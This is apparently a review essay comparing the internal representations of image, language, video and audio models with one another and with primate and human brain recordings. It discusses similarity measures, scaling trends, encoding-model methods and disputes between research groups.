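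With one gallery picture per class, the models chose the same item for 23% of the queries, but both found the right class for only 12%. Many of their shared choices were therefore wrong by ImageNet's labels but reasonable, such as a library as the nearest neighbour of a bookshop.

The revised paper replaces this test with comparisons of all pairwise similarities. For each measure, it expresses the agreement between DINOv2 and twelve language models as a share of the agreement between two image models. The share was 83% to 92% by CKA but 51% to 58% by RSA. Koepke and colleagues traced the difference to a few dominant directions in the spaces. The RSA between DINOv2 and OpenLLaMA was 0.75 when they kept only the three directions with the most variation in each space, and 0.55 when they used all the directions. CKA hardly changed, because those three directions account for 80% of its weight.

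The other directions help determine which items each model represents as similar, and adding them barely lowers agreement between two models of the same modality, so they aren't noise. They seem to contain structure that is consistent within a modality but differs between images and text. This is the paper's best evidence that image and language models organise things differently. Koepke and colleagues compare the two kinds of model to animal species living in different perceptual worlds.

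It is less clear that image and language models disagree mainly about fine detail. If they did, their agreement should be lower within classes than between them. But within classes, RSA between image and language models was 77% to 85% of the level for two image models. Between classes, it was 0.79, about 84% of the 0.94 for the least similar pair of image models. Relative to the agreement between image models, image and language models agree nearly as well about which two pictures of a dog breed are alike as about which two breeds are alike.

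Agreement between image models and language models rose with caption length but stopped improving at about 100 to 250 words, when it was still well below the level for models of the same modality. Missing information may therefore not be the only obstacle, since captions of 500 or 1,000 words would then be expected to narrow the gap further. But the extra words may add little that matters for similarity, or a language model's average over a very long caption may blur the details.

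### Several captions for one picture

The original experiment paired each picture with exactly one caption, a simplification that the theoretical argument for convergence also depends on. Koepke and colleagues removed it by using a collection that has 12 generated pictures for each text prompt. As they added pictures, the mutual kNN score for ten neighbours fell from 0.119 to 0.012. In another part of the collection, each picture has 11 generated captions, and adding these lowered the score from 0.110 to 0.008. Agreement also fell on Wikipedia pictures and captions that people had reused in several articles.

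Most of this drop is an artefact of the measure. Suppose a prompt has 12 very similar pictures. The ten nearest neighbours of one picture will probably all be among the other 11. The language model has only one copy of the prompt, so its ten nearest neighbours have to be other prompts. The two lists then have nothing in common, even if both models organise the prompts in the same way. CKA and RSA, which don't depend on a short list of neighbours, barely changed as the researchers added pictures or captions.

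In the first version of the paper, Koepke and colleagues left open whether the drop reflected weaker agreement or a limit of the measure. In the revised version, they attribute it to the measure and thank Phillip Isola, one of the four researchers who proposed the original hypothesis, for discussing their disagreements. The many-to-many test therefore doesn't show whether the cap on agreement between modalities that Huh and colleagues proposed matters in practice, but the plateau in caption length is some evidence that it does.

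### Newer language models

Huh and colleagues found their trend in language models from 2024 or earlier. To test whether it had continued, Koepke and colleagues fitted a straight line to 19 of the original models and used the line to predict how well 36 others, most of them newer, would agree with DINOv2. They scored the predictions with R², which is 1 for perfect predictions, 0 for predictions no better than guessing the 36 models' average agreement every time, and negative for worse ones.

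| Test of language ability | R² for newer models |
|---|---|
| Wikitext (predicting text) | 0.49 |
| HellaSwag (common sense) | 0.30 |
| ARC (science questions) | −0.58 |
| MMLU (general knowledge) | −0.66 |
| LogiQA2 (logic) | −1.41 |
| GSM8K (mathematics) | −1.75 |

On the last four tests, newer models scored higher than the old ones without agreeing more with DINOv2. Newer models didn't follow the trend even without the extra training that companies now use to make models follow instructions and reason step by step. This weakens the most likely alternative explanation, which is that the extra training may move models' representations away from those of image models. The result was similar for all four sizes of DINOv2, and when Koepke and colleagues replaced mutual kNN with calibrated CKA or RSA.

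A negative R² shows that the old line doesn't extend to newer models, but capability may still matter. Herbst and colleagues suspected that the captions were at fault. They measured mutual kNN between DINOv3 and 21 language models, old and new, and correlated it with the models' MMLU results. The correlation was 0.46 with the Wikipedia captions and 0.66 with DOCCI, a collection of long, careful descriptions written by people. It was still 0.59 after a language model had summarised the DOCCI captions to a tenth of their length, so accuracy and relevance seem to matter more for this trend than length. The correlation on DOCCI was 0.73 for ARC, but there was no significant correlation for GSM8K. This makes sense if the agreement reflects knowledge of what things are like, which helps more with science questions than with arithmetic.

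The two studies conflict less than they seem to. The oldest models are so much worse that a correlation across old and new models can be high even if agreement has levelled off among the newest ones. Testing only models from the past two years on DOCCI would better show whether it has. Both studies kept the image model fixed, so neither shows what happens when image and language models improve together.

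### Which items are linked and how far apart they are

Mutual kNN is local and ignores distances, while CKA covers the whole space and depends on distances. In *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (September 2026), Junwon You and colleagues try to separate these two differences with a measure that covers the whole space but ignores distances.

The measure uses a *minimum spanning tree*, the shortest set of links that connects all the items. To build one, a computer links the two closest items, then the next closest two, and so on, skipping any link between items that are already connected. A tree for n items has n − 1 links, and the score is the share of these that the two models' trees have in common.

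In the earlier kNN example, network P places the six photographs on a line in the order lizard, snake, fern, oak, dog, wolf, so its tree links each photograph to the next. Network Q uses the same order, so all five links match and the score is 1. Moving the dog and the wolf to the other end of Q's line replaces the link between the oak and the dog with one between the wolf and the lizard. The other four links remain, so the score is 0.8. CKA fell from 0.98 to 0.33 after the same move.

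For the 204 pairs of image and language models, the calibrated tree score rose with model size, much as mutual kNN did. You et al. conclude that models converge on which items are related, both locally and across the whole space.

The evidence for the second half of that claim is weak. A minimum spanning tree always links every item to its nearest neighbour, so the tree score partly repeats a kNN score with k = 1. Shi and colleagues found that these nearest-neighbour links make up about 88% of the links that the models' trees share. This overlap explains why the tree score and mutual kNN were almost perfectly correlated across the 204 pairs (0.968). The remaining shared links, which join the small clusters, are more common than expected by chance, but Shi and colleagues did not establish that the number of these links grows with model size.

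You and colleagues then added distances back in gradually. They first divided all distances in each space by a typical large distance, so that the two scales were comparable. Instead of counting every shared link as 1, they gave it the weight

w = exp(−|log(d_X / d_Y)| / t)

where d_X and d_Y are the link's lengths in the two spaces and t controls the strictness. If the lengths are equal, the weight is 1 for any t. If they differ, a smaller t gives a lower weight. The table shows the weight of a link whose lengths differ by 10%, and how much of the original scores remained on average across the 204 pairs.

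| t | Weight of a link with a 10% difference | Mutual kNN remaining | Tree score remaining |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.91 | 85.6% | 83.0% |
| 0.1 | 0.39 | 39.2% | 34.9% |
| 0.01 | 0.00007 | 5.8% | 5.5% |

Scores necessarily fall as t shrinks, but they also rose less with model size, for both language and image models. Larger models agree more on which items are linked, but their agreement on the exact lengths grows much less. Neighbour scores and tree scores behaved alike until the strictest settings, which supports the view that the important distinction is between links and lengths rather than between local and global structure.

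The table also shows that distances agree roughly, so "distances do not converge" would be too strong. The first two rows are roughly what one would expect if the length of a typical shared link differed by 10% to 20% between an image model and a language model. The measured agreement almost disappears only at t = 0.01, where a link needs to match to within a percent or two to count for much. However, this rough agreement may be easy to achieve, because distances between near neighbours in a high-dimensional space often fall within a narrow range anyway.

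### Video and sound

Gröger and colleagues ran the same comparisons with video, using four sizes of the video model VideoMAE and the same families of language models, and found broadly similar results. Calibrated CKA showed no trend. Mutual kNN rose clearly with language ability, but only for the two largest video models. The smaller ones seem to have been too weak for a better language model to raise the score much.

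You et al. tested 143 pairs of video and language models, some of which used image models on the video frames. In every pair, the two models agreed on neighbours and tree links more than expected by chance. Agreement rose with model size, but this rise again flattened as the researchers required distances to match more closely.

Koepke and colleagues extended their gallery test to 100,000 video clips and 100,000 sound recordings. As with pictures, agreement on a fixed number of neighbours fell as the gallery grew, while agreement on the nearest 1% stayed stable. The trend with language ability was weak for video and absent for sound. Koepke and colleagues suggest that the sound captions may be too short for a better language model to benefit. Nobody has yet repeated the sound test with captions as detailed as those in DOCCI.

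## Comparisons with the visual brain

Vision is a good place to start comparing networks with brains because researchers can show the same photographs to a network, a monkey or a person. Most of this work concerns the *ventral stream*, a chain of brain areas that primates use to recognise objects. Signals pass from area V1, where neurons respond to simple features such as edges, through V2 and V4 to inferotemporal cortex (IT), where neurons respond to complex shapes, objects and faces.

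Electrodes in a monkey's brain record the activity of single neurons or small groups of them. Functional MRI (fMRI) measures changes in blood oxygen in small blocks of a person's brain called *voxels*, each containing many thousands of neurons. EEG and MEG measure the brain's electrical and magnetic signals from outside the head.

### Fitting and scoring an encoding model

An encoding model predicts recorded brain activity from a network's representation. Gokce and colleagues used a typical procedure:

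1. Feed the network the photographs that the animal or person saw, and take the vector x that one layer produces for each.
2. Using most of the photographs, fit weights w and a constant b for each electrode or voxel so that w · x + b comes close to the recorded response y. The fit minimises the sum of (y − w · x − b)² plus a penalty, α‖w‖², on large weights.
3. Choose the layer and the size of the penalty using the same photographs.
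4. Predict the responses to the remaining photographs, and correlate the predictions with the real responses.
5. Divide the result by the noise ceiling.

The penalty matters because a vector often has more numbers than there are photographs. Without it, the weights could reproduce the training responses perfectly and still predict new ones badly.

The last step is there because a neuron never responds to the same photograph in exactly the same way twice, so even a perfect model would miss part of the response. Suppose that differences between photographs produce a variance of s² in the responses, that noise adds a variance of σ² to each single response, and that researchers average over m showings of each photograph. The largest share of the variance that any model can explain is then

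ceiling = s² / (s² + σ²/m)

If s² is 1, σ² is 3 and m is 3, the ceiling is 0.5, and a model that explains 0.3 of the variance reaches 60% of the ceiling. For a correlation, the ceiling is the square root of 0.5, or about 0.71.

Average ceilings in Gokce and colleagues' eight datasets ranged from 0.98 for one set of monkey recordings to 0.30 for one set of EEG recordings. Dividing by a small or uncertain ceiling magnifies errors. *Inconsistencies between human and macaque lesion data can be resolved* reports a corrected correlation of 0.95 between one network and V4, with a standard deviation of 0.30, so some individual values presumably exceeded 1, the maximum for a true correlation.

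### Better classifiers once matched the brain better

In 2014, Daniel Yamins and colleagues found that networks that recognised objects better also better predicted the responses of neurons in monkey IT. According to Linsley and colleagues, a network trained only to classify objects matched the neurons more closely than one trained to predict the neurons' responses. Later work, summarised in *STSBench*, found that the order of processing also corresponds, with early layers predicting V1 and later layers predicting V4 and IT.

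These results supported the view that object recognition had shaped this part of the brain, and that a network trained on the same task develops a similar solution. They also suggested that as engineers built better classifiers, the networks would become better models of the brain without being designed for that purpose. An early analysis of the Brain-Score benchmark found a correlation of 0.92 between a network's ImageNet accuracy and how well it predicted responses in inferior temporal (IT) cortex, although the relation was weaker among the best networks.

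Linsley, Rodriguez and colleagues (2023), in *Performance-optimized deep neural networks are evolving into worse models*, compared 104 networks on Brain-Score. On all three sets of IT recordings they examined, more accurate networks were worse at predicting the neurons' responses. They then tested 135 networks on recordings from two other monkeys. Each monkey saw 14 colour photographs, shown at up to 256 positions, so that different parts of a photograph fell within the small region of the visual field the neurons respond to. This produced a map of which parts of each photograph made the neurons fire.

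More accurate networks again matched the brain less well. The maps suggest this may be because the neurons responded to faces, objects and things that usually accompany faces, while the best-fitting units of the most accurate networks responded strongly to backgrounds. Training the networks to rely on the parts of an image that people consider important improved the match. However, the experiment used only 28 photographs and 95 neurons, all from patches of IT that respond especially to faces.

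Linsley and colleagues, whose 2025 paper put the turning point at about 70% accuracy on Brain-Score, also tested some 370 networks from TIMM, a public library of image models. About 30% of them were as accurate as people on a version of ImageNet that accepts several correct labels per picture. EVA-02, a 2023 network that outperformed people, matched IT no better than MobileNetV3, which dates from 2019. Among the less accurate networks, higher accuracy and more training data were associated with a better match to IT. Among the more accurate ones, no factor the researchers tested, including accuracy, training data, size and type of architecture, explained the differences in match.

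### A curve that flattens

In a library of existing networks, size, design and training data all vary together. *Scaling Laws for Task-Optimized Models of the Primate Visual Ventral Stream* avoids this by training more than 600 networks from scratch, with anything from one image per category to the full ImageNet or EcoSet collections. (EcoSet has 1.5 million pictures in 565 everyday categories.) Gokce and Schrimpf fitted these curves for the match to recordings and to behaviour, where C is the training computation in units of 10¹³ operations:

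S(brain) = 0.48 − 0.55 C^(−0.16)

S(behaviour) = 1 − 1.4 C^(−0.06)

The behavioural test compares which objects a network and a primate confuse with each other. The two curves give these values:

| Operations in training | Match to recordings | Match to behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| 10¹⁶ | 0.30 | 0.08 |
| 10¹⁹ | 0.42 | 0.39 |
| 10²² | 0.46 | 0.60 |

Each thousandfold increase in computation closes about two-thirds of the remaining gap to the plateau of 0.48. The last row extrapolates far beyond the networks the researchers trained, so the continued rise in behavioural match is a forecast.

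Adding data improved the match with the visual brain more than adding parameters did. With ten times the computation, the best split was estimated to be about five times as much data and twice as many parameters. The kind of data mattered too. Networks trained on photographs of places matched the brain less well than the overall trend predicted, and training on handwritten digits hardly improved the match.

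Architecture mattered mainly when training data were scarce. Convolutional networks, which look for the same small patterns everywhere in an image, matched the neural recordings fairly well even before training. Vision transformers, which build in fewer assumptions about images, matched them less well at first but caught up with enough data. Part of a high brain score may therefore come from a network's architecture, regardless of what the network has learned. Scaling improved the match to inferior temporal cortex (IT) more than the match to primary visual cortex (V1).

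In 2026, Gokce and colleagues extended the analysis to human fMRI, EEG and MEG. They fitted their curves to networks trained on at most 1.4 million different images, then tested the curves on 12 larger networks, some trained on more than two billion images. The larger networks followed the predicted trend, so the plateau is not limited to small training sets.

They also found that brain match correlated positively with classification accuracy in each of the 84 brain regions or sensor groups, both for networks trained on ImageNet and for those trained on EcoSet. In recordings that covered several stages of the monkey ventral stream, the correlation was stronger at later stages, rising from 0.62 in V1 to 0.82 in IT. Among networks with an accuracy of at least 40%, the match still rose with accuracy, but more slowly, with correlations of 0.67 for ImageNet and 0.72 for EcoSet.

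### Why one group finds a fall and the other a plateau

Both groups used a well-known set of recordings from 2015, in which monkeys saw grey-scale computer renderings of objects on unrelated backgrounds, so different recordings can't be the whole explanation. The groups differed in most other respects.

| | Linsley and colleagues (2025) | Gokce and colleagues (2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Networks | Brain-Score entries and about 370 from TIMM | 620 training runs designed for the comparison, plus 12 large networks |
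| Recordings | Two sets from monkey IT | Eight sets, from monkeys and people |
| What the trend describes | The best-matching networks at each accuracy | All networks |
| Readout | Linear, after reducing the number of dimensions | Linear, with a penalty on large weights |
| "High accuracy" | Above about 70% on Brain-Score | At least 40% |

The last row removes much of the apparent contradiction. Suppose five networks with accuracies of 40%, 50%, 60%, 70% and 80% have brain scores of 0.40, 0.42, 0.44, 0.46 and 0.45. The brain score falls after 70% accuracy, yet the correlation across all five networks is 0.92. The positive correlation that Gokce and colleagues report above 40% accuracy is therefore compatible with a modest decline among the most accurate networks.

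Accuracy also varied for different reasons in the two studies. Gokce and colleagues' networks differed largely because some were trained on far fewer images, while Linsley and colleagues' networks differed because of a decade of new designs, training methods and web-scale data. It is quite possible that more data of the same kind improves the match to the brain, but that the engineering behind the last few points of ImageNet accuracy does not.

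Linsley and colleagues weaken their case by relying on the best-matching networks. They drew their trend lines through the *Pareto frontier*. Past the network that best matches the brain, this frontier consists of the networks that no other network beats on both accuracy and brain match, so the line can only fall as accuracy rises, even if the two measures are unrelated. The position of the peak is more informative, but the network at the peak on Brain-Score came from a workshop paper on improving the prediction of neural responses. Ordinary classifiers can score below a network built for that purpose without having moved away from the brain.

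This objection applies less to the TIMM networks, since their makers were competing on image recognition. But the clearest comparisons among them are between individual networks, and some of these suggest a plateau. In the 2023 paper, for example, Linsley and colleagues report that a ConvNeXt with 74% accuracy and a ResNet with 85% predicted the neurons equally well. Their choice of layer does not explain the decline, because they reported each network's best score over all its layers, which should have favoured deep networks, including many of the newer ones.

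### Similarity to models and similarity to brains

Yu, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Local Intrinsic Dimension of Representations Predicts Alignment and Generalization in AI Models*, compared image networks, mostly ConvNeXts, with fMRI scans of people viewing natural scenes. More accurate networks predicted the scans better and were also more similar to each other. This trend seems to hold even among accurate networks, since nearly all ConvNeXts, a fairly recent design, would score above 70% on ImageNet. In some higher visual areas, the typical network reached about 60% of the noise ceiling.

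Yu and colleagues connect these trends to *local intrinsic dimension*, which is roughly the number of independent directions in which a representation varies around a given point. On a flat sheet, doubling the radius around a point takes in about four times as many neighbours (2²). In ten dimensions, it takes in about a thousand times as many (2¹⁰). The estimate at one point is

m = 1 / average of log(T_K / T_j)

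where T_j is the distance to the jth nearest neighbour, K is the number of neighbours considered, and the average runs over the K − 1 nearer ones. In a high-dimensional space, the near neighbours are almost equally far away, so the logarithms are small and m is large.

Networks with a lower local dimension were more accurate, more similar to the most accurate network, and better at predicting brain activity. Larger ConvNeXts had a lower dimension (a correlation of −0.76 with the logarithm of the number of parameters), and so did those trained on larger datasets. The correlations were weaker but still present across 51 networks from four families. These correlations do not show that lowering the dimension would make a network more like a brain, because size, data and accuracy changed too. The researchers also chose the number of neighbours that gave the best results for each comparison, 50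 for similarity between models and 1,000 for similarity to brains, which makes the correlations look stronger than a fixed number would.

Extra training on the standard ImageNet categories may help to explain the conflict over accurate networks. Yu and colleagues rank 36 ConvNeXts by how well they match a brain area that responds to bodies. For eight of them, the list includes versions before and after this training. If the list runs from worst to best, as the reported benefit of larger datasets implies, the version without the extra training matched the brain area better in all eight cases. Every network in Linsley and colleagues' TIMM comparison had trained on those categories last. The extra training can't account for the whole decline, because the ConvNeXts that started on larger datasets still mostly ranked above those trained on standard ImageNet alone. But the pattern suggests that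 specialising in a benchmark can reduce a network's match to the brain even when scale improves it.

### When very different networks tie

Either trend is informative only if the score separates networks that resemble a brain from networks that do not. Höfling and colleagues gave reason to doubt that it does when they found that very different networks tied in most brain regions. Besides the V-JEPA 2 video models, the best-matching networks included CLIP, which learned from captioned pictures, and VGGT, which learned to reconstruct scenes in three dimensions. They counted a network as tied if its average score fell within the 95% confidence interval of the best network's score. That interval is fairly wide because the experiment included only ten people, so a larger study might break some of the ties.

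They found that some networks predict a person's brain activity as well as another person's brain activity does, but this comparison favors the networks because the other person's recordings contain noise and the networks' vectors do not. When Höfling and colleagues predicted each person from the average of the other nine, which cancels much of the noise, the networks had a substantially higher standard to match. They consider this standard the more meaningful target.

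To separate the tied networks, they looked at relations between regions. They compared one person's V1 activity with each of 19 visual regions in another person, which gave 19 scores, high for V1 and closely related regions and lower elsewhere. They then made the same kind of list for the network layer that best matched V1 and correlated the two lists. They reasoned that a layer that works like V1 should resemble V1 more than it resembles a region many steps later.

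These *alignment patterns* were very consistent from person to person, and no network matched that consistency. The V-JEPA 2 models, which had the best ordinary scores, did poorly on the patterns of most regions. A network can evidently predict many brain regions well without reproducing how they differ. However, the test assumes that each region should correspond to a single layer, so a network that does the same processing as V1 but spreads it over several layers might fail.

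*Higher visual areas act like domain-general filters with strong selectivity* reports that networks trained only on fMRI recordings predicted several higher visual areas about as well as leading networks trained on visual tasks. In *Brain-optimized deep neural network models of human visual areas learn non-hierarchical representations*, St-Yves, Allen and colleagues (2023) trained networks directly on scans of V1 to V4 and found that accurate prediction did not require the layered order that earlier studies had found in image classifiers. A high prediction score therefore does not establish that a network processes images in the same sequence as the brain.

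Similarity to the brain fell most steeply with model accuracy when measured by decision-variable correlation, which compares only how two systems tell categories apart. Qian and colleagues used the same 2015 recordings as Linsley and colleagues and Gokce and colleagues, so differences in the monkeys or images cannot explain why their results disagree. Qian and colleagues also tested two popular remedies. Networks trained to resist *adversarial* changes, tiny alterations to an image that fool a classifier, had an average correlation of 0.27 with the brain, compared with 0.29 for ordinary networks. Networks trained on larger or more varied datasets averaged 0.24. The adversarially trained networks agreed strongly with one another, at 0.69, so they converged on a solution that differs from the brain's.

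Qian and colleagues may have exaggerated the decline by always using a network's second-to-last layer, while the other groups searched for the layer that fitted best. In a network tuned closely to ImageNet's thousand categories, the second-to-last layer may be the most specialised, and an earlier layer could match the brain better. The recordings also come from only two monkeys, with 100 neurons each.

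### Can a plateau hide divergence?

A network can become less like the brain while its encoding score stays flat, because the fitted weights can ignore features that the brain region does not represent. If a later version of a network adds a hundred features for watermarks and background textures, it can predict the region's responses as well as before, even though photographs that share a watermark or texture now have more similar representations in the network than in the brain.

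RSA and CKA scores, which compare whole tables of similarities, would change if such additions were large enough. Gokce and colleagues repeated their scaling analysis with these scores and found a weaker trend in the same overall direction as with encoding models. This is some evidence against a large hidden divergence over the range they tested, but it is not decisive, because they kept the layers that had worked best for the encoding models and did not correct the RSA and CKA scores for noise.

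A plateau can also understate the agreement, because scores rise when researchers fit the weights to more recordings. For four of the six datasets large enough to test, the fitted curves rise to 1.0, which would mean that networks already contain everything needed to predict the responses. That limit is largely theoretical. For one EEG dataset, the remaining gap is proportional to the amount of data raised to the power of about −0.05, so halving it would take about a million times as many recordings. The estimated limits are lower for the two datasets with the highest scores, at a little above 0.9 for monkey electrode recordings and about 0.8 for fMRI.

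Further training on brain recordings raised the scores slightly, so the plateau is not a fixed limit of the architectures either. Networks that reach the same plateau may still have different representations, because two networks that each explain half of a region's response may explain different halves. Fitting both networks to the recordings together would help settle this, since a joint score well above either separate score would mean that each network captured something the other missed.

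## Comparisons with the brain during language

Developers have released families of language models that differ mainly in size, and one family, Pythia, includes copies saved throughout training. Researchers can therefore track how the match to the brain changes with model size and with the amount of training text, which is harder with ready-made image networks.

Most of this work concerns the *language network*, a set of areas in the left frontal and temporal lobes that respond strongly to sentences and weakly to lists of made-up words. People with damage to only these areas lose language but can keep arithmetic and general reasoning, as AlKhamissi, Tuckute and colleagues (2025) recount in *From Language to Cognition*. As in vision, researchers mostly use encoding models, giving a person and a language model the same text.

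### A gain that levels off

Hong, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Larger language models better align with neural representations of natural language*, recorded activity through electrodes on the surface of the brain while ten epilepsy patients listened to a 30-minute podcast. They compared models from four families, with 82 million to 70 billion parameters. For each of 160 electrodes that responded to language, they fitted encoding models for every layer and 161 time offsets around each word, and kept the best score. Keeping the best score favours deeper models, as it does in comparisons between networks, but probably only slightly, because neighbouring layers and offsets give similar scores.

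Each tenfold increase in parameters raised the average score by about the same amount. The score also rose with size among four models with 125 million to 20 billion parameters, all trained on the same text. The larger three predicted activity significantly better than the smallest at about a third of the electrodes.

Encoding scores stopped improving above about 7 billion parameters, and one model with 66 billion scored lower than smaller ones. Prediction of the podcast's words, however, kept improving with model size. Hong and colleagues suggest that the largest models differ mainly in how well they handle rare constructions, which seldom appear in a podcast of about 5,000 words. Encoding scores rose when the researchers used more of the recording, but that doesn't show that the largest models would benefit most from a longer one.

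Brain scans suggest an even earlier plateau. *Linguistic properties and model scale in brain encoding* (Oota, Rowtula and colleagues, 2026) used fMRI recordings of nine people listening to stories. In three model families, models with 3 billion parameters predicted the scans about as well as models with 7 to 14 billion, while models with 1 to 1.5 billion did clearly worse. But each model received at most 20 preceding words at a time, so the larger ones may not have benefited from being better at processing long passages.

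In *Brain-Language Model Alignment*, López-Cardona, Idesis and colleagues (2025) treat such results as a test of the platonic representation hypothesis. If models approach a representation of reality and brains represent the same reality, larger and more capable models should match brains better. The researchers conclude that the 25 fMRI studies they reviewed support this prediction, although some findings fit it less well. For instance, Hosseini and colleagues (2024) found that training on 100 million words, roughly what a child might hear, already gave a nearly maximal match. Twenty-two of the 25 studies used encoding models, so a weakness of that method could affect most of the evidence.

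### Holding the number of dimensions fixed

Larger models usually have longer vectors, ranging from 768 to 8,192 numbers in Hong and colleagues' study. Each number is another predictor for the encoding model, and even random predictors can help if there are enough of them.

Lin, Zhu and Schuler (2025) measured this effect in *Vectors from Larger Language Models Predict Human Reading Time and fMRI Data* by comparing trained Pythia models with untrained copies. An untrained network mixes recent words in thousands of random ways, and a regression can pick out the mixtures that happen to match the human data. The researchers made 20 comparisons, using vectors from four depths in each model to predict two sets of fMRI recordings and three sets of reading times.

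On most datasets, larger untrained models predicted the human data better than smaller ones did. Trained models' advantage over untrained ones shrank with size in all 20 comparisons, significantly in 14. On three of the five datasets, the advantage fell to zero at a few billion parameters. Lin and colleagues conclude that most of the apparent benefit of size comes from the number of predictors.

That conclusion is stronger than subtraction can support. Suppose a small model scores 0.10 after training and 0.04 before, while a large one scores 0.14 and 0.12. The lead falls from 0.06 to 0.02, although the large trained model predicts best. A lead of zero also does not show that training contributes nothing, because trained and untrained vectors may predict different parts of the response. A better test would fit both sets of vectors together and calculate

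contribution of training = R²(both together) − R²(untrained alone)

AlKhamissi and colleagues controlled for vector length by taking the same number of units from every model. They chose the 128 units that responded most selectively to sentences over lists of non-words, the same comparison neuroscientists use to locate the language network in a person. With this control, the average match to the brain declined from the Pythia model with 1 billion parameters to the one with 6.9 billion. Using 1,024 or 4,096 units hardly changed the ranking.

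Two other analyses reduced each model's vectors to the 50 directions in which they varied most, and the gain remained in both. In Hong and colleagues' own check, the scores were much lower but still rose with size. They calculated the directions separately for the training and test parts of the podcast, so the two sets of directions may not have matched, which would explain some of the drop. *Scaling and context steer LLMs along the same computational path as the human brain* (Raugel, d'Ascoli and colleagues, 2025) used MEG recordings of three people who each listened to ten hours of audiobooks. Raugel and colleagues predicted the model's vectors from the brain recordings rather than the reverse, so every model had the same number of predictors.

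| Study | Control | Effect of model size |
|---|---|---|
| Lin and colleagues | Subtract the score of an untrained copy | Benefit of training shrinks |
| AlKhamissi and colleagues | 128 sentence-selective units | Match declines above 1 billion parameters |
| Hong and colleagues | 50 main directions | Match rises |
| Raugel and colleagues | 50 main directions, predicted from the brain | Match rises, then levels off |

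Three of the four studies used Pythia models, so the choice of models can't be the main reason for the disagreement, but the controls may be. The 50 main directions summarise how a model distinguishes the words of a story, whereas units that respond more to sentences than to non-words may mostly indicate that the input is a sentence, and a larger model's advantage could be in other units. The longer vectors clearly account for part of the raw gain, but we can't yet say they account for all of it.

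### Scans taken close together

The way researchers divide their recordings into training and test sets can inflate scores as well. Brain signals measured with fMRI change slowly, so scans taken a few seconds apart resemble each other whatever the person is reading. Suppose the responses to four successive sentences are 1.0, 1.2, 1.4 and 1.6, only because the signal drifts. If the third sentence is in the test set and the others are in the training set, averaging its two neighbours predicts its response perfectly without any information about language.

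Hadidi, Feghhi and colleagues (2025), in *Illusions of Alignment Between Large Language Models and Brains*, argue that such shuffled splits have produced many influential but unreliable findings. They mainly challenge a 2021 study by Schrimpf and colleagues, which reported that models better at predicting the next word also predicted brain activity better. Hadidi and colleagues could reproduce that result with a model that used no linguistic information, only the similarity between neighbouring scans. When they reanalysed the same data with neighbouring scans kept together in either the training or the test set, the relationship effectively disappeared.

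They also found that simple variables, mainly a word's or sentence's position and the rate at which words arrived, predicted brain activity about as well as trained language models did, and fully accounted for the success of untrained models.

The neuroscientist Samuel Nastase, a co-author of Hong and colleagues' study, responded in *Open reviews* (2025). He calls the criticism of shuffled splits "unequivocally correct" but warns against extending it to the whole field. Many groups already kept neighbouring scans together, and two found the link between next-word prediction and brain prediction in larger or longer recordings. The datasets in the 2021 study had only five to ten participants each, and some used isolated sentences or short passages. Nastase also objects to studying only areas that respond more to sentences than to non-words, because an area that responds equally strongly to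 every sentence would qualify but give an encoding model little variation to predict.

The critique affects the studies of scale unevenly. Hong and colleagues divided their podcast into ten continuous segments, so shuffling cannot explain their result. Lin and colleagues, however, divided one of their fMRI datasets as the 2021 study did, and it is one of the three on which training seemed to contribute nothing. When AlKhamissi and colleagues held out whole topics from the same dataset, trained models' scores halved and untrained models' scores fell even more. A shuffled split on this dataset therefore favours untrained models and makes the benefit of training look too small.

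### Grammar early, knowledge later

AlKhamissi and colleagues studied how the match between language models and the brain changes during training. They tested eight Pythia models, with 14 million to 6.9 billion parameters, at 34 points from before training to about 300 billion tokens. They compared the models with five sets of brain recordings, four from fMRI and one from electrodes.

They also tested the models on two kinds of competence. *Formal competence* is knowing linguistic rules, such as the one that makes "the keys are" correct and "the keys is" wrong. *Functional competence* is using language to reason and to apply knowledge of the world, including physical and social common sense.

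Untrained models matched the brain about half as well as trained ones, mainly because their architecture combines information from several words. The match stayed near that level for the first 128 million tokens, then rose sharply and peaked at about 8 billion tokens, less than 3% of the way through training. Formal competence levelled off at about 4 billion tokens, while functional competence kept growing. Across training, the match tracked formal competence significantly more closely than functional competence.

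AlKhamissi and colleagues infer that the language network mainly represents linguistic structure, and that models "outgrow" it as they acquire other abilities. The timing supports this only loosely, since anything models learn early and then retain, such as common word meanings, would follow a similar curve. The match to the brain also began to rise before scores on the grammar tests did. (The researchers suggest that tests marked simply right or wrong may hide gradual progress.)

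The result is less clear for SmolLM2-360M, a model from another family. Between 250 billion and 4 trillion training tokens, its functional score rose from 0.52 to 0.57, while its formal score hardly changed. Its average match to the brain rose almost as much as the functional score, from 0.50 to 0.54, but it fluctuated enough along the way that the rise could be noise. The match also differed hugely between datasets. At the last checkpoint, it was slightly above the estimated noise ceiling for one set of recordings and only 5% of the ceiling for another.

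### Why better predictors can fit readers worse

People read some words more slowly than others, and one reason is that some words are harder to predict. The standard measure of this is *surprisal*:

surprisal = −log₂ P(word | preceding words)

A word with a probability of 1/2 has a surprisal of 1 bit, and one with a probability of 1/1,024 has a surprisal of 10 bits. If a language model's predictions match human readers' expectations, its surprisal should be high where readers slow down.

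AlKhamissi and colleagues compared models' surprisal with the reading times of 180 people who had read stories one word at a time. During roughly the first 2 billion tokens of training, models that matched reading times better also matched the brain better. The relationship then disappeared, and in larger models it became negative late in training. The researchers attribute this to the models becoming better than people at predicting the next word.

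Studies comparing fully trained models have found the same problem. In several cited by Lin and colleagues, including Oh and Schuler (2023), surprisal from larger and more accurate models predicted reading times less well. In a 2024 follow-up, Oh, Yue and Schuler attribute this to word frequency. Suppose a story mentions a rare bird. A small model might give its name a probability of 1/1,024, while a large one that has learned about the bird from the web might give it 1/16. The surprisal drops from 10 bits to 4, but a reader who barely knows the name will presumably still slow down.

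This is good evidence that the most capable models' expectations differ from those of ordinary readers, but weaker evidence about their representations, because surprisal depends on the final output. Kuribayashi and colleagues (2025) calculated surprisal from intermediate layers and found a better fit, so a large model may pass through a more human-like stage before its final prediction. Lin and colleagues' results on vectors are evidence against this, since the benefit of training shrank with model size on all three sets of reading times, but the problems with subtraction affect those results too.

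### Separate neurons for separate abilities

If models outgrow the language network, they may be becoming less like people, or they may only be acquiring abilities that people have in other parts of the brain. Human brains have separate networks for formal reasoning such as mathematics and logic, reasoning about the physical world, and thinking about other minds. AlKhamissi and colleagues did not compare models with these networks because the texts in existing datasets don't reliably engage those networks.

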